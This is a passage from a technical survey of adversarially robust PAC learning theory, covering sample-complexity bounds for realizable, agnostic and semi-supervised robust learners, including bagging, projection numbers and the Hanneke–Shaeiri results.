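Each of f₁ and f₂ gives p and p′ the same label, so the learner cannot tell the points apart. But their correct labels are opposite, since the adversary uses p when y = +1 and p′ when y = −1. In a copy that does not appear in the training sample, the learner is wrong with probability close to 1/2 whatever labels it chooses.

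The same happens for every d. A learner with at most 2B hypotheses can split them into two groups of at most B. Each hypothesis the learner has gives the same label to the point with b = +1 whose J is one group and the point with b = −1 whose J is the other group, while each hypothesis it lacks gives them opposite labels. RERM's choice of what to return could reveal something about the order of the points, but d* − 1 answers contain only a limited number of bits, and there are too many copies for this information to help much with a random new one. Montasser's calculation gives an expected robust risk above 0.49.

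The obstruction disappears with 2B + 1 different hypotheses. At most B of them can be in J, so their majority vote gives every point its label b, which is always correct. A learner that knew all of H would need no calls to RERM, because it could give each point the label that most hypotheses in H give it. The theorem therefore limits methods that use RERM as a black box, as both bagging learners do, but does not raise the number of examples needed.

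Ordinary learning has no such obstruction. Hanneke's optimal learner of 2016 votes over about m^0.79 hypotheses. Larsen (2022), in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner*, showed that logarithmically many bootstrap samples in m are enough, and later work reduced the number of hypotheses to three. One run of empirical risk minimization does not always reach the optimal rate, since for some classes every proper learner needs an extra factor of log(1/ε). Three hypotheses suffice because the test point is random, and two of them are rarely wrong at the same random point. An adversary can search U(x) for a point where two of the three are wrong, so more voters are needed to ensure that the majority is right throughout U(x).

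### When a proper learner is enough

The counting proof also helps to identify classes that proper learners can learn. A proper learner cannot output a vote, but it can output a member of H that resembles the vote. The *projection number* k of H measures how close the resemblance can be. It is the smallest whole number k ≥ 2 such that, for any finite collection of hypotheses in H, some member of H agrees with their majority vote at every point where fewer than 1/k of them disagree with that vote. Thresholds have k = 2, because the threshold with the median cut agrees with the vote wherever the vote is not tied.

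The 2019 class that no proper learner can robustly learn has an infinite projection number. For any k, if we take more than k different hypotheses from one copy of its construction, at most one of them gives −1 to any given point of that copy. The share giving −1 is therefore below 1/k at every point, so the projected hypothesis would have to give +1 to the whole copy, but the class contains no such hypothesis.

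If k is finite, Hanneke and Shaeiri show that a proper learner succeeds for every U with order

(k·d·log k + log(1/δ))/ε

examples. The learner runs RERM on all subsets and outputs the member of H that the projection property provides. If this hypothesis is wrong at a perturbation of an omitted example, at least a share 1/k of the voters must be wrong there too. The counting proof, with 1/k in place of 1/2, bounds the number of leave-one-out mistakes by order k·d·log k. For the high-probability bound, a vote over different values of t would again be improper. The learner therefore picks a few of these hypotheses at random and keeps the one with the fewest robust mistakes on fresh examples.

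This result is new even without an adversary. In 2020, Bousquet, Hanneke, Moran and Zhivotovskiy proved a bound for ordinary proper learning that grows with k² instead of k.

### Robustness can still cost examples on a particular distribution

The new theorem may seem to conflict with a 2018 result on mixtures of two Gaussians. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, by Ludwig Schmidt and four co-authors, showed that robustness raises the number of examples needed in that setting from a constant to at least order √n/log n.

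Both results hold because the 2018 paper fixes a family of distributions and the 2026 bounds take the worst case over all of them. Halfspaces in n dimensions have VC dimension n + 1, so on its hardest distributions ordinary learning already needs order n/ε examples. For n = 10,000, √n/log n is only about 11. The Gaussian data are unusually easy for ordinary learning, and robustness removes some of that advantage without pushing the cost above the ordinary worst case. (Gaussian tails also rule out zero robust risk for a halfspace, so the relevant worst case is the agnostic one, which is higher still.)

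The theorem also does not imply that adversarial training will generalize well, because the guarantee applies only to a vote over many runs of RERM. In experiments, continued adversarial training can lower the robust error on the training data while raising it on new data, which practitioners call robust overfitting. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest training several networks adversarially on random parts of the data and combining their predictions, but they leave open whether this reduces the overfitting.

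## The agnostic case, 2019 to 2026

Suppose again that H contains every classifier and U(x) is the whole input space, so the learner only has to choose between the two constant classifiers. In the realizable case, one example is enough to choose correctly.

In the agnostic case both labels can occur. If 55% of them are +1, the constant +1 has robust risk 0.45 and the constant −1 has robust risk 0.55, so a learner that must come within 0.05 of the best has to find the more common label. A majority count finds it with probability 95% after about 270 examples. If only 50.5% of the labels are +1, it takes about 27,000. A margin one tenth as large requires a hundred times as many examples, which is the 1/ε² rate for finding the more likely side of a biased coin.

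Most problems are agnostic, if only because the adversary can push some inputs across any reasonable boundary. In the first section's example, where inputs are uniform and the adversary can move them by up to 0.05, no threshold has robust risk below 0.1. Below, η is the smallest robust risk in H, which is 0.1 in that example and zero in the realizable case.

### Reducing the agnostic case to the realizable one

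In 2019 Montasser and colleagues showed how to turn any realizable robust learner into an agnostic one. They adapted a reduction that Ofir David, Shay Moran and Amir Yehudayoff had published in 2016 for ordinary learning. It starts from a learner A that reaches robust risk 1/3 with m₀ examples in the realizable case, and it works on a sample S of m examples as follows:

1. Run RERM on S and set aside every example on which the resulting hypothesis is robustly wrong. The remaining examples, S′, form a largest possible part of S on which some hypothesis in H is robustly right.
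2. Boost A on S′, as in the realizable proof for D_U(H). After T = 1 + 48 ln m rounds, each of which trains A on m₀ examples from S′, the majority vote is robustly right on all of S′.
3. Bound the vote's risk on new examples by its short description, since m₀T examples from S determine it.

With 1,000 examples in the threshold problem, RERM sets aside the 100 or so within 0.05 of its cut, and the vote is robustly right on the rest. Even if the vote makes a robust mistake on every example set aside, it makes no more of them on S than the best hypothesis in H.

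The third step is where ε² comes in. In the realizable case, a classifier with robust risk above ε has to get through the whole sample without a mistake, which has probability at most about e^(−εm). Here even good classifiers make mistakes, so the proof has to compare a classifier's share of mistakes on the sample with its true risk. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true risk of one fixed classifier exceeds its sample share by more than ε with probability at most e^(−2ε²m). Adding up over all the classifiers that m₀T examples can describe, Montasser and colleagues find that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the vote's robust risk is at most

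η + 2√((m₀T ln m + ln(2/δ))/m),

provided that m is at least 2m₀T. The sample complexity is therefore at most of order

(m₀/ε²) log²(m₀/ε) + log(1/δ)/ε².

The bound depends on the realizable learner A only through m₀, the number of samples A needs to reach the constant error 1/3, so it doesn't matter how many A needs to reach smaller errors.

If A is the 2019 voting learner, m₀ is of order d·d* up to logarithmic factors. This proved that a finite VC dimension is enough for agnostic robust learning under every U, though the bound can be exponential in d.

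### The gap for a given pair

In 2022 Montasser and colleagues applied the same reduction to the learner they had obtained from the global one-inclusion graph. That learner reaches risk 1/3 with D examples, where D is the dimension D_U(H), so the agnostic sample complexity is at most of order

(D/ε²) log²(D/ε) + log(1/δ)/ε².

A finite D_U(H) is also necessary, because an agnostic learner must succeed on realizable distributions too. The same dimension therefore determines learnability in both the realizable and agnostic cases.

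Montasser and colleagues also describe this bound as tight up to logarithmic factors, but the lower bound they use is the realizable one, of order D/ε, which matches the upper bound in D but not in ε. At ε = 0.01, the two differ by a factor of 100 even without the logarithms.

Their 2019 lower bound of order dim_U(H)/ε², where dim_U(H) is the robust shattering dimension, is sharper in ε. It closes the gap when dim_U(H) and D_U(H) differ by at most a constant factor. Both are 1 in the example that opens this section, so 1/ε² is the right rate there. They are also close for halfspaces when the adversary can corrupt all but k features, and for every class when there is no adversary.

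The gap in ε thus matters only for pairs where dim_U(H) is much smaller than D_U(H). Conjecture 2 of the 2022 paper is close to a claim about whether the ratio D_U(H)/dim_U(H) can grow without limit. For a hypothetical pair with dim_U(H) = 1 and D_U(H) = 100, at ε = 0.01 and ignoring constants and logarithms, both lower bounds would be 10,000 examples and the upper bound would be a million.

The proof of the sharper bound doesn't extend to D_U(H) in any obvious way. It requires that, for every pattern of biases towards one original of each shattered point, some hypothesis in H is robustly correct on all the favoured originals at once. Robust shattering guarantees such a hypothesis, but the subgraphs that make D_U(H) large need not.

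The true rate may be lower than D/ε². For multiclass learning without an adversary, *Sample Complexity of Agnostic Multiclass Classification* found that the Natarajan dimension governs the 1/ε² term and the DS dimension only the 1/ε term. Since dim_U(H) resembles the Natarajan dimension, the robust counterpart would be dim_U(H)/ε² + D_U(H)/ε, the sum of the two known lower bounds. None of the papers covered here proves this upper bound.

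### The best rate over all perturbation maps

For question (b), which asks how many examples suffice whatever U is, the gap has closed. The first improvement came from applying the old reduction to a better realizable learner. Montasser used bagging as A, for which m₀ is of order d, and obtained a robust risk of at most

η + C√((d log² m + log(1/δ))/m)

for some constant C. This removes the exponential dependence on d but keeps the two logarithms. At m = 10,000, (ln m)² is about 85. The bound also has the same form for every η, so it still gives a rate of 1/ε² when η is tiny or zero.

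Hanneke and Shaeiri note that their own realizable learner would give a similar result with this reduction, or with the general one that Max Hopkins, Daniel Kane, Shachar Lovett and Gaurav Mahajan published in 2022 in *Realizable Learning Is All You Need*. Either way, logarithmic factors remain and the bound doesn't improve as η shrinks. They therefore analyze bagging directly in the agnostic case. Their theorem says that for every H of VC dimension d and every U, an improper learner has, with probability at least 1 − δ, robust risk at most

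η + C(√(η(d + log(1/δ))/m) + (d + log(1/δ))/m).

When η is zero, only the last term remains, and this is the realizable rate of the previous section. When η is a constant, the square root dominates and gives the agnostic rate. To come within ε of η, the learner needs at most of order

(d + log(1/δ)) · (η/ε² + 1/ε)

examples. For ε = 0.01, leaving out the constant, the second factor is 100 at η = 0, 200 at η = 0.01, 1,100 at η = 0.1 and 5,100 at η = 0.5. So the full agnostic price applies only when even the best hypothesis is often wrong. The square root of η appears for the same reason as in coin tossing, where the number of heads in m tosses fluctuates by about √(ηm) if heads have a small probability η.

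The bound matches the lower bounds for ordinary learning, so it is optimal up to a constant factor.

### Why a majority vote is not enough

In the realizable case, binomial bagging takes a majority vote of the hypotheses that RERM returns for all subsets of the sample. In the agnostic case, Hanneke and Shaeiri keep the *score* of each input, which is the share of these hypotheses that label it +1, and learn a threshold for the score.

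The choice of cut can change the robust error. Suppose 30% of the examples have label +1 and the adversary can push their scores down to 0.4. The rest have label −1 and a score of 0 at every perturbation. A majority vote, which cuts at 0.5, is robustly wrong on 30% of the examples, while a cut at 0.3 is robustly right on all of them.

In general, the loss of a score on an example is the largest share of hypotheses that are wrong at any single perturbation of that example. In this case the loss is 0.6 on the positive examples and 0 on the others, so the average is 0.18. A majority vote is robustly wrong wherever the loss exceeds 1/2, so its risk can be almost twice the average loss. This factor doesn't matter when the target is zero, but when the target is η = 0.1, it could leave the learner's risk near 0.2 however many examples it had.

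The full learner divides its m examples into three blocks of size k = m/3. It computes a bagging score from the first t examples for each t from k to 2k − 1 and averages these k scores. It then picks the cut that makes the fewest robust mistakes on the last block. The analysis has three corresponding steps.

### Step one: a truncated leave-one-out bound

Take any sample of n examples, and let pᵢ be the loss on example i of the score built from the other n − 1. Let r be the smallest number of robust mistakes that any hypothesis in H makes on the sample. Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that, for every α > 0,

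the sum of max(pᵢ − α, 0) over all i is at most r + C·d/α.

To see why, consider only the N examples with pᵢ above α, and for each of them fix a perturbation zᵢ at which a share pᵢ of the hypotheses are wrong. Draw a random subset of the sample by keeping each example with probability 1/2, and run RERM on it. The proof compares its mistakes at the zᵢ on the two sides of the draw:

- **Kept examples.** On these, RERM makes no more robust mistakes than the best hypothesis for the whole sample does. That hypothesis makes r mistakes in total, and the subset keeps half of them on average, so the expected number is at most r/2.
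- **Omitted examples.** Example i is missing with probability 1/2, and RERM is then wrong at zᵢ with probability pᵢ. The expected number of mistakes is half the sum of these pᵢ.

For a hypothesis fixed in advance, the two numbers would be equal on average, because a coin toss decides which side each example goes on. RERM's hypothesis depends on the tosses, but a class of VC dimension d can fit N coin tosses only to a limited extent, so the difference is at most of order √(dN). The sum of these pᵢ is therefore at most r + c√(dN) for some constant c.

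In the realizable proof, RERM made no errors on the kept examples, which directly gave a bound of order d. Here the remainder √(dN) can grow with the sample. Subtracting α from each pᵢ removes αN from the sum, which keeps the remainder bounded, since c√(dN) − αN is at most c²d/(4α) for every N. With c = 1, d = 16 and α = 0.1, the remainder is at most 40, whereas √(dN) is 400 at N = 10,000.

### Step two: averaging over prefixes

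The second step turns this statement about fixed samples into one about the true risk. As in the realizable proof, it tests the score from the first t examples on example t + 1 and analyzes the result in two directions.

Given the first t examples, the truncated loss on example t + 1 is an unbiased estimate of the score's expected truncated loss on D. Given the first t + 1 examples but not their order, the expected value of that same loss is the leave-one-out average from step one, which is at most (r + C·d/α)/(t + 1). The term r/(t + 1) is no larger than the share of those examples on which any given hypothesis in H makes a robust mistake.

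Standard concentration inequalities connect the two directions. Each use costs a factor 1 + α and an extra term of order log(1/δ)/α in the summed losses. With high probability, the average truncated loss of the k scores is then at most

(1 + α)³η + C(d + log(1/δ))/(αm).

The realizable learner combined its prefix classifiers by another majority vote, which can double the risk. Averaging the k scores avoids this because the truncated loss is convex in the score, so the truncated loss of the averaged score is at most the average of the k individual losses.

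### Step three: learning the cut

The last step is to turn the averaged score into a classifier by choosing a cut. If the cut is chosen uniformly between 0 and 1, the classifier is robustly wrong on each example with probability equal to the score's loss on it. Some cut therefore has a robust risk no greater than the score's average loss. In the example above, the cuts from 0 to 1 have an average risk of 0.18, though the cut at 0.3 has risk zero. For the truncated loss, Hanneke and Shaeiri average over cuts between α and 1 − α, which increases the bound on the risk by a factor of 1/(1 − 2α).

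To find a good cut, the learner needs only one number from each held-out example, which is the highest score among the perturbations of x if the label is −1 and the lowest if the label is +1. Comparing that number with the cut shows whether the classifier is robustly correct on that example. The remaining problem is therefore the ordinary, non-robust one of learning a threshold on a line, a class of VC dimension 1. Hanneke and Shaeiri use a bound for this step from *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (2026) by Markus Engelund Mathiasen, Jian Qian and Nikita Zhivotovskiy.

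With B = (d + log(1/δ))/m, the three steps together give a robust risk of at most

η + C(αη + B/α).

A smaller α reduces the first term in the parentheses and increases the second. Choosing α proportional to √(B/(B + η)) balances them and gives the theorem. Because α appears only in the proof, the learner doesn't need η as an input. It doesn't use d either.

The learner requires a lot of computation because it runs RERM on every subset of up to 2m/3 examples. Hanneke and Shaeiri work out a version for the realizable case that uses less computation by sampling subsets at random. Montasser's agnostic learner makes only on the order of d*(log m + log(1/δ)) calls to RERM. It is computationally efficient if d* is modest, RERM is efficient, and the robust loss of a hypothesis is easy to evaluate.

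The table compares the agnostic bounds, without δ and constants. The first three rows also omit logarithmic factors.

| Learner | Examples |
|---|---|
| RERM | v/ε² |
| Voting learner of 2019, with the reduction | d·d*/ε² |
| Graph learner of 2022, with the reduction | D_U(H)/ε² |
| Bagging, with the reduction | (d/ε²) log²(d/ε) |
| Bagging with a learned cut | d(η/ε² + 1/ε) |

### When labels are the scarce resource

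All these bounds are on the number of labelled examples. Unlabelled examples are often much easier to obtain, and in *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability*, Attias, Hanneke and Mansour (2022) asked how many labels a robust learner needs if it also has unlabelled examples from the same distribution.

The answer involves the largest number of points that H can label in every possible way while keeping the label constant across each point's perturbation set. Attias and colleagues call this quantity VC_U(H). Work in 2019 showed that it does not characterize robust learnability.

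VC_U(H) is never larger than dim_U(H), and for the touching intervals it is zero while dim_U(H) is infinite. In that example, U(0) and U(2) share only the point 1, which can be labelled either +1 or −1. The learner knows that 0 has label +1 and 2 has label −1, but it doesn't know which of the two inputs occurs, and this determines the correct label of the point 1. An unlabelled example provides that information as well as a labelled one.

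If the learner knew exactly which inputs can occur, it would need labels only for an ordinary learning problem. It could discard every hypothesis that is not constant on each of those inputs' perturbation sets. Any remaining hypothesis that is correct at x is also robustly correct there, and the remaining class has VC dimension at most VC_U(H) on the inputs that can occur. Attias and colleagues show that on the order of (VC_U(H) + log(1/δ))/ε labels are necessary and sufficient in this case, and that a proper learner can succeed with that many.

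With a finite unlabelled sample, their learner for the realizable case proceeds in four steps:

1. Replace each hypothesis by a partial concept that is undefined at x if the hypothesis is not constant on U(x). The class of these partial concepts has VC dimension VC_U(H).
2. Use the labelled examples to learn this class to ordinary error ε/3. The result, h₁, is accurate on new inputs but not necessarily on their perturbations.
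3. Let h₁ label the unlabelled examples.
4. Run an agnostic robust learner on these newly labelled examples, with accuracy ε/3.

The last step needs an agnostic learner even though the original problem is realizable, because h₁ gets some labels wrong. The perfectly robust hypothesis has robust risk at most ε/3 on the relabelled data. The agnostic learner therefore achieves robust risk at most 2ε/3 on that data, and returning to the true labels adds at most another ε/3.

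This takes on the order of

(VC_U(H)/ε) log²(VC_U(H)/ε) + log(1/δ)/ε

labelled examples. The lower bound of order (VC_U(H) + log(1/δ))/ε holds even with unlimited unlabelled data, so the labelled sample size is optimal up to logarithmic factors. The number of unlabelled examples is whatever the agnostic learner in the last step requires. Using the 2019 voting learner, Attias and colleagues put it at order d·d*/ε, up to logarithmic factors. The 2026 theorem improves this to order (d + log(1/δ))/ε, since the smallest robust risk on the relabelled data is at most ε/3 and the theorem is nearly as strong there as in the realizable case.

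Part of the reduction in labelled examples that Attias and colleagues reported in 2022 came from comparing with a supervised bound that was exponential in d. That part no longer holds, because order d/ε labelled examples are now known to be enough without unlabelled data. Supervised and semi-supervised learning are still separated, however, because a learner without unlabelled data needs at least order dim_U(H)/ε labelled examples. With n pairs of touching intervals, this lower bound is order n/ε, while VC_U(H) is zero and the semi-supervised learner needs only order log(1/δ)/ε labels, regardless of n. In ordinary learning VC_U(H) equals d, so no comparable reduction exists.

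Even with unlabelled data, however, every proper learner fails on a version of the 2019 construction, whatever finite number of labelled and unlabelled examples it receives. The labels in this version are all +1, so the difficulty is guessing which of the unseen inputs can occur.

### Labels in the agnostic case

If η is positive, the same four-step learner reaches a robust risk of at most 3η + ε with on the order of VC_U(H)/ε² labels, up to logarithmic factors. The factor of 3 comes from the relabelling. The classifier h₁ now has error up to η + ε/3, so the best hypothesis in H can have robust risk up to 2η + ε/3 on the labels that h₁ assigns. The agnostic learner adds ε/3, and returning to the true labels adds η + ε/3.

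Attias and colleagues give a lower bound of order (dim_U(H) + log(1/δ))/ε² on the number of labels needed to reach η + ε instead, even for a learner that knows the distribution of the inputs. The following class shows why unlabelled data may not help. Take n groups of five inputs a, a′, b, b′ and z. Every hypothesis gives +1 to a and a′ and −1 to b and b′, and the label of z is free. The adversary can move a or b to z, a′ to a, and b′ to b. It can also move z to a or b, which have opposite labels, so no hypothesis is robustly right on z. Here VC_U(H) is zero and dim_U(H) is n.

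Let a, a′, b and b′ be equally common, with correct labels at a′ and b′ but noisy ones at a and b. A good classifier still has to give +1 to a and −1 to b, or it will be robustly wrong on every example at a′ or b′. Its only real choice is the label of z. With +1 it is robustly right on the positive examples at a and wrong on everything at b, and with −1 it is robustly right on the negative examples at b and wrong on everything at a. The better choice depends on whether a has the label +1 more often than b has the label −1. If these frequencies are 0.75 + ε and 0.75 − ε in an unknown order, a learner can find the order only from labels, and it needs about 1/ε² of them for each group.

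A multiple smaller than 3 might still be possible with few labels, but not one below 3/2. For every γ > 0, Attias and colleagues construct a pair for which on the order of VC_U(H) labels cannot guarantee a risk of (3/2 − γ)η + ε, even with unlimited unlabelled data. They leave open which multiple between 3/2 and 3 is best possible.
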